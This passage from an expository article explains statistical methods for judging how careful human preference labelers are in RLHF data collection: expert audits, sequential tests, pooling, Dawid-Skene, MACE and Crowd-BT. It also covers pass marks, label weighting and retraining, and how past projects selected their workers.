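The developer also has to know c, and can't work it out from agreement data alone. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers implies that c times η was 0.26, the same as the kappa calculated earlier. That could mean that c was 0.26 and the workers were always careful, or that c was 0.52 and they guessed half of the time. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs an outside estimate of c, for example from colleagues who label the items under supervision and are almost certainly paying attention.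 If these colleagues agree with the trusted labels 80% of the time, c is about 0.6. An error in this estimate affects every worker's score. A worker with 70% agreement has an effort rate of 1.0 if c is 0.4, 0.8 if c is 0.5, and 0.67 if c is 0.6.

A developer who only wants to rank workers by how careful they are doesn't need the exact value of c, as long as it is positive and the workers labeled similar items. Ranking them by agreement rate gives the same order as ranking them by estimated effort rate. Liu and colleagues also prove that once c is known, the plain average of agreements contains all the information about effort in the record of agreements. Improving on that average would require additional information, such as which items were the clearest.

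### How many comparisons an expert would have to audit

Liu and colleagues used the effort model to ask how much checking a developer would need in practice. An expert inspects n randomly chosen labels from one worker and decides whether the worker's effort rate is at most η₀ or at least η₁. In their main calculations, η₁ is 1, so the test has to distinguish a fully careful worker from one who guesses on, for example, 20% of comparisons. The expert can fail a careful worker or pass a careless one, and the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least

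$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

Here D measures how different the two workers' labels would look on an average comparison. It is close to zero when opinion is evenly split.

This bound was calculated for four preference datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, bringing the errors down to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 audited comparisons per worker. Skywork needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

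A simplified case shows why clarity matters. Suppose careful readers split 75 to 25 on every comparison, and the careless worker has an effort rate of 0.8. The two error probabilities then add up to at least 26% after 100 comparisons and at least 2% after 500. If careful readers split 95 to 5 instead, the minimum is below 3% after only 50 comparisons.

If each worker produces 1,000 labels per week, auditing a few hundred of them weekly would take up a large share of the project. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can pay experts to do this much checking could have them do the labeling instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts. They propose having workers label some items twice, which doesn't require trusted answers.

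These figures are lower bounds, so real audits would need more. They apply to the best possible test, even one that uses the exact share of people who prefer each response, which no expert knows. In the simplified case with a 75-to-25 split, a test based on agreement with the majority answer would have errors totaling about 20% after 500 comparisons, roughly ten times the theoretical minimum. The test is also harder if the developer wants to identify workers with an effort rate of 0.96 rather than perfect ones.

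The estimates of how clear the comparisons are may be less reliable than the mathematics. For HelpSteer, the researchers derived preference probabilities from average ratings on five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. If they put these averages into the Bradley-Terry formula, as they seem to have done, a one-point lead on all five attributes would give a probability of only 73%. That would make a fairly clear preference look vague and inflate the number of audits. For UltraFeedback, the scores came from GPT-4. For Skywork, the probabilities came from a reward model built by the dataset's developers. That model had probably been trained on many of the same comparisons, so its probabilities may have been too close to 0 or 1. The contrast between clear and vague datasets is surely real, but the range of 100 to 500 is best read as an order of magnitude.

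If the developer accepts a 10% chance of each kind of error and c is 0.5, it takes about 520 items to distinguish an effort rate of 0.8 from 1, but only about two dozen to distinguish a careful worker from one who always guesses. With clear items and c at 0.9, the numbers fall to about 65 and seven. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore identify workers who don't read the items, but it can't reliably rank workers who read most of them.

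### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Giving every worker 100 benchmark items wastes many of them. If a worker gets nine of the first ten clear items wrong, the other 90 are unlikely to change the decision about that worker. In sequential testing, the developer checks the evidence after every item and stops when it is strong enough to decide.

The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in manufacturing. The developer chooses two accuracies to tell apart, such as 90% for a good worker and 70% for a poor one, and keeps a running total. Each answer changes the total by the logarithm of how much more likely that answer is from the good worker:

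- A right answer adds ln(0.90/0.70), or 0.25.
- A wrong answer adds ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10.

For error rates of about 5%, testing stops when the total reaches +2.94 or −2.94. The test classifies a worker who starts with 12 right answers in a row as good, and one who starts with three wrong answers as poor. Each wrong answer cancels out more than four right ones. On average, the test takes about 20 to 25 items for a worker at either level, while a fixed-length test would need about 40 for the same accuracy.

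The stopping limits keep the error rates low. A developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every item, and stops the first time a worker looks bad, will wrongly fail far more than 5% of good workers, because each check is another chance for a good worker to look bad by luck.

Klie and colleagues tested sequential inspection on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. They used it to decide whether to accept or reject each dataset by inspecting some of its labels. The strict standard treated an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, while the relaxed standard used 2% and 5%. CoNLL 2003, a collection of news sentences with marked names, had errors in 6.4% of its sentences, and a collection of IMDB film reviews had errors in 2.0%.

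| Dataset and standard | Fixed sample | Sequential, no limit | Sequential, with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 92 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 92 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 627 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 620 | 155 |

The sequential figures are averages over 1,000 simulations. The savings were very large for CoNLL 2003, which was clearly bad. They were much smaller for the film reviews under the strict standard, because the error rate of 2.0% lies between the acceptable and unacceptable levels, so the evidence stayed mixed. Without a limit, sequential inspection could take twice as long as inspecting a fixed sample. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping once the sequential sample reaches the size of the fixed sample, then applying the fixed sample's decision rule.

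Sequential testing should likewise quickly identify workers who are very good or very bad, but save much less testing on those in between, who are the hardest to judge. It fits easily into a labeling job because benchmark items already arrive one at a time. New workers can get these items often at first and less often once their results are clear, which also slows the leaking of items.

The developer could also choose each benchmark item based on the worker's answers so far, for example by giving another medical comparison to someone who has just missed two. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) combines a sequential test with a similar rule, which chooses the next worker to ask rather than the next item.

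### Borrowing information from other workers

A new worker's first 20 answers are not the only evidence about that worker. If most people on the project have a true accuracy near 80%, someone who gets 20 of 20 right is probably very good and somewhat lucky, and someone who gets 10 of 20 right is probably poor and somewhat unlucky. Pooling builds this into the score by pulling each worker's result toward the average:

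$$\text{pooled score} = \frac{k + Cm}{n + C}$$

Here k is the number of right answers out of n, m is the average accuracy of all workers, and C determines how strongly a worker's score is pulled toward m. This is the same as giving every worker C extra items, answered with average accuracy.

With m at 80% and C at 20, a worker who scores 20 of 20 gets a pooled score of 90%. A worker who scores 93 of 100 gets 90.8% and ranks higher, which is reasonable because there is much more evidence for that score. For a worker who scores 15 of 20, the pooled score rises to 77.5%, and the 95% range narrows from 53–89% to about 64–89%.

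C should reflect how much workers differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, a suitable value is m(1 − m)/s² − 1. A value of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about nine points when the average is 80%. The developer can estimate s by taking the variance of the workers' scores, subtracting the part due to luck, and taking the square root. When the number of items equals C, luck accounts for half of the variance in scores.

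Researchers already use this approach in systems that combine labels from several workers. The algorithm in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) pulls a worker's estimated accuracy toward the group average when there is little data. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) explains that a system relying on reliability estimates from only a handful of labels may give nearly all the weight to one lucky worker, which is no better than choosing a worker at random. Pooling keeps the weights close together, much like a majority vote, until there is enough data to justify separating them.

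Pooling can also be misleading if the average doesn't describe any actual worker. Suppose that 80% of the workers have a true accuracy of 90%, and the other 20% are guessing. The average is 82%, and with C at 20, a worker who gets 12 of 20 right receives a pooled score of 71%. That score suggests a careful but weak worker, and this group has none. A calculation that allows for two kinds of worker gives a 99% probability that this one is guessing. Before pooling, the developer should plot the workers' scores to see whether they form one cluster or two.

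The choice of group also matters. Pulling a lawyer's score toward the average of a general crowd would understate the lawyer's accuracy on legal comparisons, while a careless worker hired through a good vendor would score too high if pulled toward the average of that vendor's workers. The developer can avoid this problem by pooling only the worker's own results. If someone has answered 100 items but only eight medical ones, the developer can pull the medical score toward that worker's overall score, and give the medical results more weight as the worker answers more medical items.

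## Scoring workers without trusted answers

A benchmark takes expert time to build, and workers gradually learn to recognize its items. A developer can also score workers from their labels alone, by checking whether they repeat their choices or agree with one another. These checks don't compare the labels with a right answer, so a worker with poor judgment can still score well.

### Asking the same worker twice

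The simplest check is to show a worker some comparisons a second time and count how often the choice stays the same. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the effort model, call this self-consistency monitoring. A worker who flips a coin both times will repeat the same choice half the time. Careful workers may also waver, so the model gives them a probability of δ/2 of changing their answer:

$$P(\text{same choice}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

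With an effort rate of 0.8 and a δ of 0.1, a worker makes the same choice on a repeated item 86% of the time. The formula has the same form as the one for agreement with an expert, but with 1 − δ in place of c, which measures how strongly expert and worker opinion coincide. Repeated items are therefore more informative than expert checks when 1 − δ is larger than c. If δ is 0.1 and c is 0.5, about 60 repeats give the developer as much information about this worker's effort as about 340 expert judgments.

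In calculations by Liu and colleagues, repeats had the largest advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, where opinion on most comparisons is nearly evenly split, and a smaller advantage on clearer datasets such as Skywork. They reason that experts often disagree with careful workers on close comparisons, while each worker's own taste stays fairly steady. In one set of calculations, they assumed a δ of only 0.02.

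Real people may change their answers far more often. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. That puts 1 − δ at 0.36 if they were always careful, and at 0.45 if they were careful 80% of the time. In either case, expert checks with a c of 0.5 would have been more informative than repeats. Participants also changed their answers more often on comparisons they found close, where repeats are supposed to help most.

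The advantage of repeats over expert checks depends on whether people disagree because each has steady tastes. If instead every careful person has an 80% chance of choosing response A each time they see the comparison, they will repeat their own choice 68% of the time. They will also agree with an expert with the same 80% chance 68% of the time, so repeats and expert checks are equally informative.

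The formula also assumes that a worker who judged a comparison carefully once will do so again. If effort varies independently between viewings, η² replaces η. A worker with an effort rate of 0.8 who always gives the same answer when careful then repeats 82% of choices rather than 90%, and a developer using the original formula would estimate the effort rate at 0.64. This doesn't change how workers rank, but it could make a fixed cutoff too strict. Memory raises the estimate instead, because a worker who recognizes a comparison can repeat an earlier guess. The repeats should therefore come days later, or at least after many other comparisons.

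A worker who consistently applies a wrong rule will pass. Someone who always chooses the longer response, or always puts friendliness above accuracy, never changes their answer, so their estimated effort rate by the formula is 1 if δ is zero. Swapping the two responses on the second viewing reveals a habit of picking one side, but not a preference for length.

### Agreement with other workers

If several workers label the same comparison, the developer can score each by how often they agree with the rest. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) tested this on three Mechanical Turk datasets that had expert answers. Workers judged the meaning of words, the order of events, and whether one sentence followed from another. Workers' average agreement with each other correlated with their accuracy against the expert answers at 0.73 to 0.81. Average kappa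 did about as well on two of the tasks, but its correlation was only 0.13 on word meanings, where nearly everyone correctly gave the same few answers.

Scoring workers by how often they agree with their peers works when careless workers make different mistakes, since careful workers tend to reach the same answer. It fails when most workers take the same shortcut. Suppose seven of ten workers always choose the longer response, and the other three always choose the better one. If the longer response is better half the time, the seven agree with one another on every comparison and with the careful three on half of them. Their average agreement with their peers is 83%, compared with 61% for the careful workers. A developer who dropped the three lowest scorers would remove all the careful workers.

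A worker can also score low because of the comparisons they happened to receive. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among MultiPref's labelers to measure the strength of each preference. A reward model trained with this measure scored three percentage points higher on RewardBench than a standard one, which suggests that the agreement reflected real differences between comparisons. A worker who receives many close comparisons will look unreliable, so the developer should compare workers on the same items or assign items at random.

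### Estimating the answers and the workers together

Peer agreement gives a careless colleague's opinion as much weight as a careful one's. The developer would like to give reliable workers more weight, but has to know the right answers to find out who is reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this problem while studying errors in patient records. For comparisons, a simple version of their method has four steps:

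1. Take the majority vote on each comparison as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy as the share of provisional answers they matched.
3. Use these accuracies to calculate how probable each answer is, giving accurate workers more weight.
4. Estimate the accuracies again from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For the third step, suppose that a worker with 90% accuracy chooses A and two workers with 60% accuracy choose B. Assume that each response was equally likely to be better before the votes and that the workers' errors are independent. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, even though B received more votes. It would take six workers with 60% accuracy to outweigh the one with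 90%.

The method doesn't know these accuracies at the start. If the same three workers label a very large number of comparisons, the estimates change as follows:

| Stage | Estimate for the 90% worker | Estimate for each 60% worker | Probability that the 90% worker is right against both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| After 1 round | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| After 5 rounds | 77% | 64% | 51% |
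| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

Dawid and Skene's abstract describes the procedure as "slow but sure", which fits this example. The method can separate the workers because the two weaker ones agree with each other on 52% of comparisons, while each agrees with the stronger one on 58%. Distinguishing these rates reliably takes several hundred shared comparisons, so the method gives little information about a worker who has labeled only 20.

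The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can also detect a worker who favors one side. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated votes about product categories. The method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote at recovering the true labels. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when the simulation included no adversarial workers. The simulation favored the method because workers voted independently and every item had a true label.

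Independence is the assumption that real workers are most likely to violate. In the example with ten workers, the majority vote always goes to the longer response. The method then estimates that the seven workers who follow length are 100% accurate and that the three careful workers are 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Further rounds don't change these estimates, so the careful workers' votes get no weight. This is worse than using a simple agreement rate, which put the careful workers above 50%.

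Errors can also coincide because some items are hard for everyone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label depends on the worker's ability and the item's difficulty. Workers therefore lose less credit for missing a hard item. GLAD doesn't solve shared shortcuts, because comparisons on which everyone picks the longer response will look easy.

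### MACE and workers who stop trying

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), introduced by Hovy and colleagues, is closer to the effort model. In this model, a worker gives the correct label with some probability and is otherwise "spamming", which means drawing a label from a personal habit such as flipping a coin or favoring the first option. The method estimates this probability as a trust score for each worker, along with the worker's habit and the correct labels.

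On the three Mechanical Turk datasets, MACE's trust scores correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' true accuracy, clearly better than agreement rates did. Correlations this high required an added assumption that most workers either try or don't, with few in between. Without it, the correlation for word meanings was 0.44. The gain in label accuracy was smaller. MACE was 93% accurate on whether one sentence followed from another, compared with 90% for a majority vote, and the two methods tied at 99% on word meanings. MACE is thus more useful for judging workers than for correcting labels when most workers are good.

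MACE's main weakness for preference labeling is its assumption that any worker who tries will choose the correct label. If careful workers split 80 to 20 on every comparison, they would receive trust scores of about 0.6, because MACE would count their differences in taste as spamming.

In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used MACE to decide which workers to remove. They had about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers judge how long the person behind each social media post would stay in the city it was sent from. For each batch, they removed the worker with the lowest MACE trust score and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68.

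That figure is weak evidence of the quality of the remaining labels. As Hovy and colleagues had warned, removing the workers who agree least always raises agreement, and there is no natural point at which to stop. Yu and colleagues also had six language models answer the same question, and excluded two for low agreement. The combined answers of the other four matched the workers' combined answers on only 36% of the posts, compared with about 46% expected by chance. The models may have been at fault, but the workers' high agreement with one another isn't enough to establish that.

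### Crowd-BT for pairwise comparisons

Dawid-Skene and MACE treat every comparison as a separate question. But responses often appear in more than one comparison, such as when a developer ranks several answers to one prompt. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, used these connections in a method called Crowd-BT. It adds an accuracy q for each worker to the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the probability that the worker picks A is

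$$P(\text{worker picks } A) = q\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{b}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}$$

A worker with a q of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and one with a q of 0.5 guesses. For values in between, Crowd-BT is the same as the effort model with η equal to 2q − 1. A worker with a q below 0.5 tends to choose the worse response, perhaps because they misread the question. Crowd-BT reverses such a worker's labels instead of ignoring them.

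The method can estimate the scores and accuracies together even when each pair has only one label. In a simulation with 100 items and 4,000 pairs labeled once each, the estimated accuracies correlated at about 0.95 with the true ones. The method ordered about 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 85% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It can't estimate the scores and accuracies together if every response appears in only one comparison, as in many preference datasets, because nothing then connects one worker's labels to another's.

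The improvement on real data was much smaller. Chen and colleagues had 624 workers make 12,728 judgments about which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for Bradley-Terry. These workers were fairly good, so Crowd-BT had less to correct.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that Crowd-BT suits workers who guess or sabotage, but not judges who differ in how well they can tell similar responses apart. A less discerning judge may get obvious comparisons right and guess only on close ones. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) modeled this by dividing the difference between two scores by a number specific to each judge. A larger number brings the judge's choices closer to 50–50, especially when the scores are already similar.

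They tested the method on summaries of news articles, with eight language models as judges. The resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.505 with human ratings, compared with 0.484 for Crowd-BT and 0.494 for a Bradley-Terry model that gave every judge equal weight. The new method also used the judges' stated probabilities, which human workers rarely provide. Crowd-BT used only the judges' choices, so the comparison slightly favors the new method.

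The reliability scores correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge matched human ratings, but at 0.90 with how rarely it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Like repeated items, they can therefore miss a consistent bias, because a judge who always prefers the longer summary never makes such a loop. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without trusted answers, no method of this kind can distinguish a consistent majority with a shared bias from a minority that is right.

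### Anchoring the estimates with a few benchmark items

The labels alone can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse, because the reverse fits just as well if every worker's accuracy q becomes 1 − q. A few trusted answers can resolve this ambiguity. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, when average worker accuracy was only 33%, adding five comparisons with known answers raised the share of pairs that Crowd-BT ordered correctly from 11% to 90%. The five answers made no difference when the average worker was at least as accurate as random guessing.

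*VGGSounder* (2025), a project that labeled sounds and images in videos, kept the answers to trusted items fixed throughout the Dawid-Skene calculation and used each worker's results on those items as the starting estimate of their error rates. MACE can also use fixed answers, and Hovy and colleagues found that they improved its results more than those of a majority vote, especially when there were few fixed answers.

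The starting estimates matter more when most workers share a shortcut. Suppose the ten workers from the earlier example label 1,000 comparisons, including 20 benchmark items, and the longer response is correct on ten of the 20. If the developer fixes the 20 benchmark answers but starts from the majority vote on the rest, the workers who follow length match 990 of the 1,000 provisional answers and the careful workers match about 510, so the method still gives more weight to the workers who follow length. If the developer instead starts from each worker's accuracy on the benchmark items, the workers who follow length score 50% and the careful workers score 100%. The careful workers then determine the answers to the other 980 comparisons, and continue to do so in later rounds.

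This only works if the benchmark includes enough items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the longer response were right on 14 of the 20 items, the seven workers would each start with an estimated accuracy of 70%. The method treats their identical votes as independent evidence, so together they would slightly outweigh two workers with 95% accuracy.

Anchoring is also essential when there are only two labelers, since their agreement rate can't show which one is making the mistakes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine labels from two language models and took the starting error rates from 400 items that people had labeled.

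### Ordinary users as labelers

Chatbot users also produce preference labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to their question and asks which they prefer. The user knows better than a hired worker what they wanted, but has no particular reason to choose carefully. The developer can't easily insert benchmark items, because users write their own prompts. It also can't expect users to judge the same responses twice.

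Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose building a check into the responses. One comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response in a share μ of comparisons, a user with attentiveness η, which works like the effort rate, chooses it with probability

$$P(\text{stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

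If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and one who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then infers each user's attentiveness from their choices. The developer can then train only on labels from the attentive users. Cai and Li report that this improved the resulting model.

A user's choices alone are not enough to determine how attentive the user is. Let μ be how often an attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks it 60% of the time might be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or attentive only a fifth of the time and choosing at random otherwise if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. If 21 of 30 labels favor the stronger model, the 95% interval for μ is about 52% to 83%. That is too wide to determine how attentive anyone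 is, but it doesn't affect the ranking of users who share the same μ.

Scoring an individual user also takes a lot of data. With μ at 70%, estimating one user's attentiveness with a standard error of 0.1 takes more than 500 choices. Most users probably make far fewer, so the method is better at separating large groups of users than at judging any one user.

Users may also have good reasons not to favor the stronger model. Someone who asks only simple questions may find both models equally good, and the method will wrongly score their even split as random clicking. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. Neither would help if the stronger model also writes longer responses, because a user who always picks the longer one would look unusually attentive.

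## Deciding which workers to keep

After scoring its workers, a developer can remove the low scorers and their labels, give those labels less weight in training, or retrain them and test them again. Removal is the simplest choice, but some careful workers fail a short test by bad luck, so removal also discards good labels.

### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose 100 workers have each labeled the same number of comparisons. Seventy of them are careful and pick the better response 75% of the time, while the other 30 guess. Overall, 67.5% of the labels are right. The developer gives everyone a 20-item benchmark test and keeps those who get at least 13 items right. About 90% of the careful workers and 13% of the guessers pass. The 67 workers who remain are right 73.5% of the time, but the developer has lost a third of its labels.

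Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more a better label is worth. A rough measure of the information in one label from a worker with accuracy a is

$$(2a-1)^2$$

On a scale where a guesser's label is worth 0 and a perfect worker's label is worth 1, a label is worth 0.25 at 75% accuracy and about 0.06 at 62.5%. A developer would therefore need four times as many labels at the lower accuracy to learn the same amount. Counting one label per worker, the original set provides 100 × 0.35², or 12.3 units of information, and the filtered set provides 67 × 0.47², or 14.8 units. The developer gains information despite having fewer labels.

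Other pass marks give different results:

| Items right to pass | Careful workers kept | Guessers kept | Accuracy of remaining labels | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 70 | 30 | 67.5% | 12.3 |
| 11 | 69 | 12 | 71.2% | 14.6 |
| 12 | 67 | 8 | 72.5% | 15.1 |
| 13 | 63 | 4 | 73.5% | 14.8 |
| 14 | 55 | 2 | 74.2% | 13.3 |
| 15 | 43 | 1 | 74.6% | 10.6 |

A pass mark of 15 out of 20 is too high here, even for a developer that wants workers with 75% accuracy. Scores on 20 items vary so much by luck that this mark removes 27 of the 70 careful workers and leaves the developer with less information than if it had not tested anyone.

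The best pass mark also depends on how many workers are guessing. If only ten of the 100 guess, the unfiltered labels are worth 20.3 units. A pass mark of 13 lowers this value to 19.9, while the best mark, 11, raises it to 21.2. Cai and Li found the same pattern when they trained language models on labels from simulated users. Removing a small share of users worked best when most were attentive, and stricter filtering worked better when more were careless.

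A longer test makes the choice easier. With 40 items and a pass mark of 25, about 97% of the careful workers and 8% of the guessers pass, and the total rises to 16.5 units. Identifying every guesser perfectly would give 17.5.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a developer knows how closely careful workers and experts tend to agree, the best test it can base on a worker's agreement with an expert is a simple cutoff. The proof doesn't determine where to set the cutoff, which depends on how harmful it is to drop a careful worker or keep a careless one.

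### Testing before or after the work

The table assumes that the developer has already bought the labels and can't replace those it discards. A developer that tests applicants before they start can replace each one who fails with one who passes. Accuracy then matters more, because filtering no longer reduces the number of labels. A group of 100 workers who each got at least 13 right is worth 22.1 units, and a group of 100 who each got at least 15 right is worth 24.3.

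To fill 100 places, the developer has to test about 150 people at a pass mark of 13 and about 228 at a pass mark of 15. If it pays 20 cents per test item, the extra tests cost about $310. If each worker then labels 1,000 comparisons at the same rate, the labels cost $20,000 and contain about 10% more information than they would at the lower mark, a gain worth much more than the extra tests cost. If each worker labels only 100, the labels cost $2,000 and the same gain is worth less than the extra tests cost.

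These calculations treat errors as independent. Errors that many workers share are worse than the measure indicates, because collecting more labels doesn't average them out. A worker who always picks the longer response may be only as accurate as one who guesses at random, but their labels can train the model to favor longer responses.

### Weighting instead of removing

A pass mark of 13 excludes a worker with 12 right answers but treats workers with 13 and 20 as equals. A developer can avoid this sharp cutoff by weighting each label, which means multiplying the correction the label causes during training by a number between 0 and 1.

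In the example, a sensible weight is the probability that the worker is careful. Each additional right answer triples the odds:

| Items right out of 20 | Probability that the worker is careful |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12% |
| 11 | 28% |
| 12 | 54% |
| 13 | 78% |
| 14 | 91% |
| 15 | 97% |

With these weights, the labels are worth 15.6 units, only slightly more than the 15.1 from the best pass mark. The gain is small because most workers' scores place them clearly in one group or the other. Weighting is more useful as protection against a badly chosen pass mark, which can lose several units. But it requires an estimate of how many workers are guessing, and real workers rarely fall into two neat groups.

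*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes exclusion as a conservative approach that may discard useful labels and is most appropriate when the problems come from identifiable workers or comparisons. Its alternative is to weight labels by the worker's consistency, by how consistently people judge the comparison, and by how much the choice depends on how the question is framed.

Weighting makes the most sense for labels the developer already has. It doesn't save money on future work, because a guesser whose labels have a weight of 0.1 is still paid as much as anyone else.

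### Second tests and retraining

Of the 33 workers who fail the original test at a pass mark of 13, about seven are careful. If everyone who failed takes another test with 20 new items, about six of those seven pass, along with three guessers. This raises the value of the labels from 14.8 to 15.7 units, even if nobody learns anything between the tests. It also cuts a careful worker's chance of removal from 10% to 1%, which matters to people who depend on the job.

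Retraining can achieve more than removal because it produces good labels as well as preventing bad ones. Suppose that half of the guessers who failed become careful workers after someone explains the task, and that everyone who failed then takes the second test. The next batch of labels would be worth 18.9 units, more than the 17.5 the developer would get by removing every guesser without replacing them.

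Half is an optimistic assumption. Someone who guesses because the instructions were confusing may improve after an explanation, but someone who guesses to save time already knows how to do the job. The benchmark can help tell these workers apart. A worker who does well on clear items but misses those that depend on a rule is a good candidate for retraining.

A worker with a very low score has probably misunderstood the question, because a guesser would get five or fewer of 20 items right only about 2% of the time. For example, a worker for Bai and colleagues who moved from the harmfulness job to the helpfulness job without noticing the change would have consistently chosen the wrong response, and a short message could have fixed the problem.

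An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some evidence that better guidance improves workers' labels. The same workers labeled three similar sets of comparisons. For one set, they saw only the conversation and two responses, and their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 percentage points. For another, they also had guidelines and notes on matters such as the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good response should contain, and their labels improved the model by 1.1 points.

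Since the same people did the work, differences between workers cannot explain the result. But reward models trained on the three sets before this experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.7 is only suggestive. The experiment also changed the guidelines and the notes together, and it gave workers help during the task instead of retraining people who had failed.

### How projects have selected workers

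InstructGPT workers who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with one another about five percentage points less often than a second group who had not taken it. This weakens the case for screening but doesn't prove that the test was useless, because agreement within a group is not the same as accuracy, and the second group may have come from a pool that vendors had already selected.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses. They identified the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk, roughly 20 people who together had produced about 80% of the data, and read some of these workers' conversations instead of checking everyone's. They looked for sophistication and variety, kept working with a selected group, and banned a few people whose work was very poor. They also tried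 recruiting from the general and international pools, but spot checks suggested that the quality was considerably lower.

This method was quick, and writing is easier to assess than a series of choices between two responses. But the researchers did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They later noted that their agreement with the workers, 63%, was lower than the agreement in InstructGPT and in earlier work on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues.

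The low figure doesn't show whether good writers make good judges. People who wrote sophisticated conversations faced harder choices, so selecting them may have lowered agreement even if their judgment was excellent. If 20 people produced 80% of the data, each produced about 4% of it, or thousands of comparisons. The developer could have tested their judgment by giving each of them 100 benchmark items, which would have taken only 2,000 additional labels.

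Researchers who want to record different preferences have more reason to be careful about removing workers, because unusual choices are part of what they want to measure. One unexpected answer is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) introduces one such dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from workers in five countries. About 44% of the labels come with a written explanation, which can help distinguish an unusual preference from a careless choice.

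Strict screening can also make a project very slow. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked people whether it would be fair for a moderator to delete one of two similar comments but not the other. On Mechanical Turk, they admitted only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more, but just 140 of the first 500 submissions were acceptable. They then required workers to answer two multiple-choice questions correctly before starting.

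With the test, the share of acceptable submissions rose from 28% to 65%, but the researchers needed about three weeks to collect 203 submissions, compared with four hours for the first 500. About 130 of the 203 were usable, fewer than in the first four hours. The researchers removed the test to save time, and quality and speed returned to about their earlier levels. A team with a fixed deadline may therefore prefer to accept many bad submissions and discard them, if it can check them all. The researchers had to examine about 3.6 submissions for every usable one without the test and about 1.5 with it.

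Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026) went further in discarding work afterward. For *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, they asked customers of a fashion website to rate computer-generated images of people wearing different clothes, in return for a chance to win a gift voucher worth about $20. Each customer rated 50 images as natural, slightly unnatural or unnatural, and five of these had obvious answers. The researchers removed people who failed the obvious items, gave the same answer more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60% of the images.

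These rules cut the ratings by 58%, from 1,149,144 to 480,412. The team then dropped whole questionnaires with low agreement, which left 431,800 ratings. Average Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Part of that increase was inevitable, because two of the filters selected people or questionnaires for agreement. Checking workers on obvious items is the most convincing part of the procedure, because a worker could pass that check while disagreeing with everyone else about the difficult images. The higher alpha doesn't show that a model trained on the remaining ratings would be better than one trained on all of them.

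### What wrong labels do to the trained model

Filtering is worthwhile only if wrong labels do enough damage to justify losing some good ones. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*) measured this damage by adding errors deliberately. They used a large reward model as the source of correct preferences, changed some of its labels, and trained a small language model on the result with DPO. They then used the reward model to measure how often the small model's responses were better than the ones it gave before this training.

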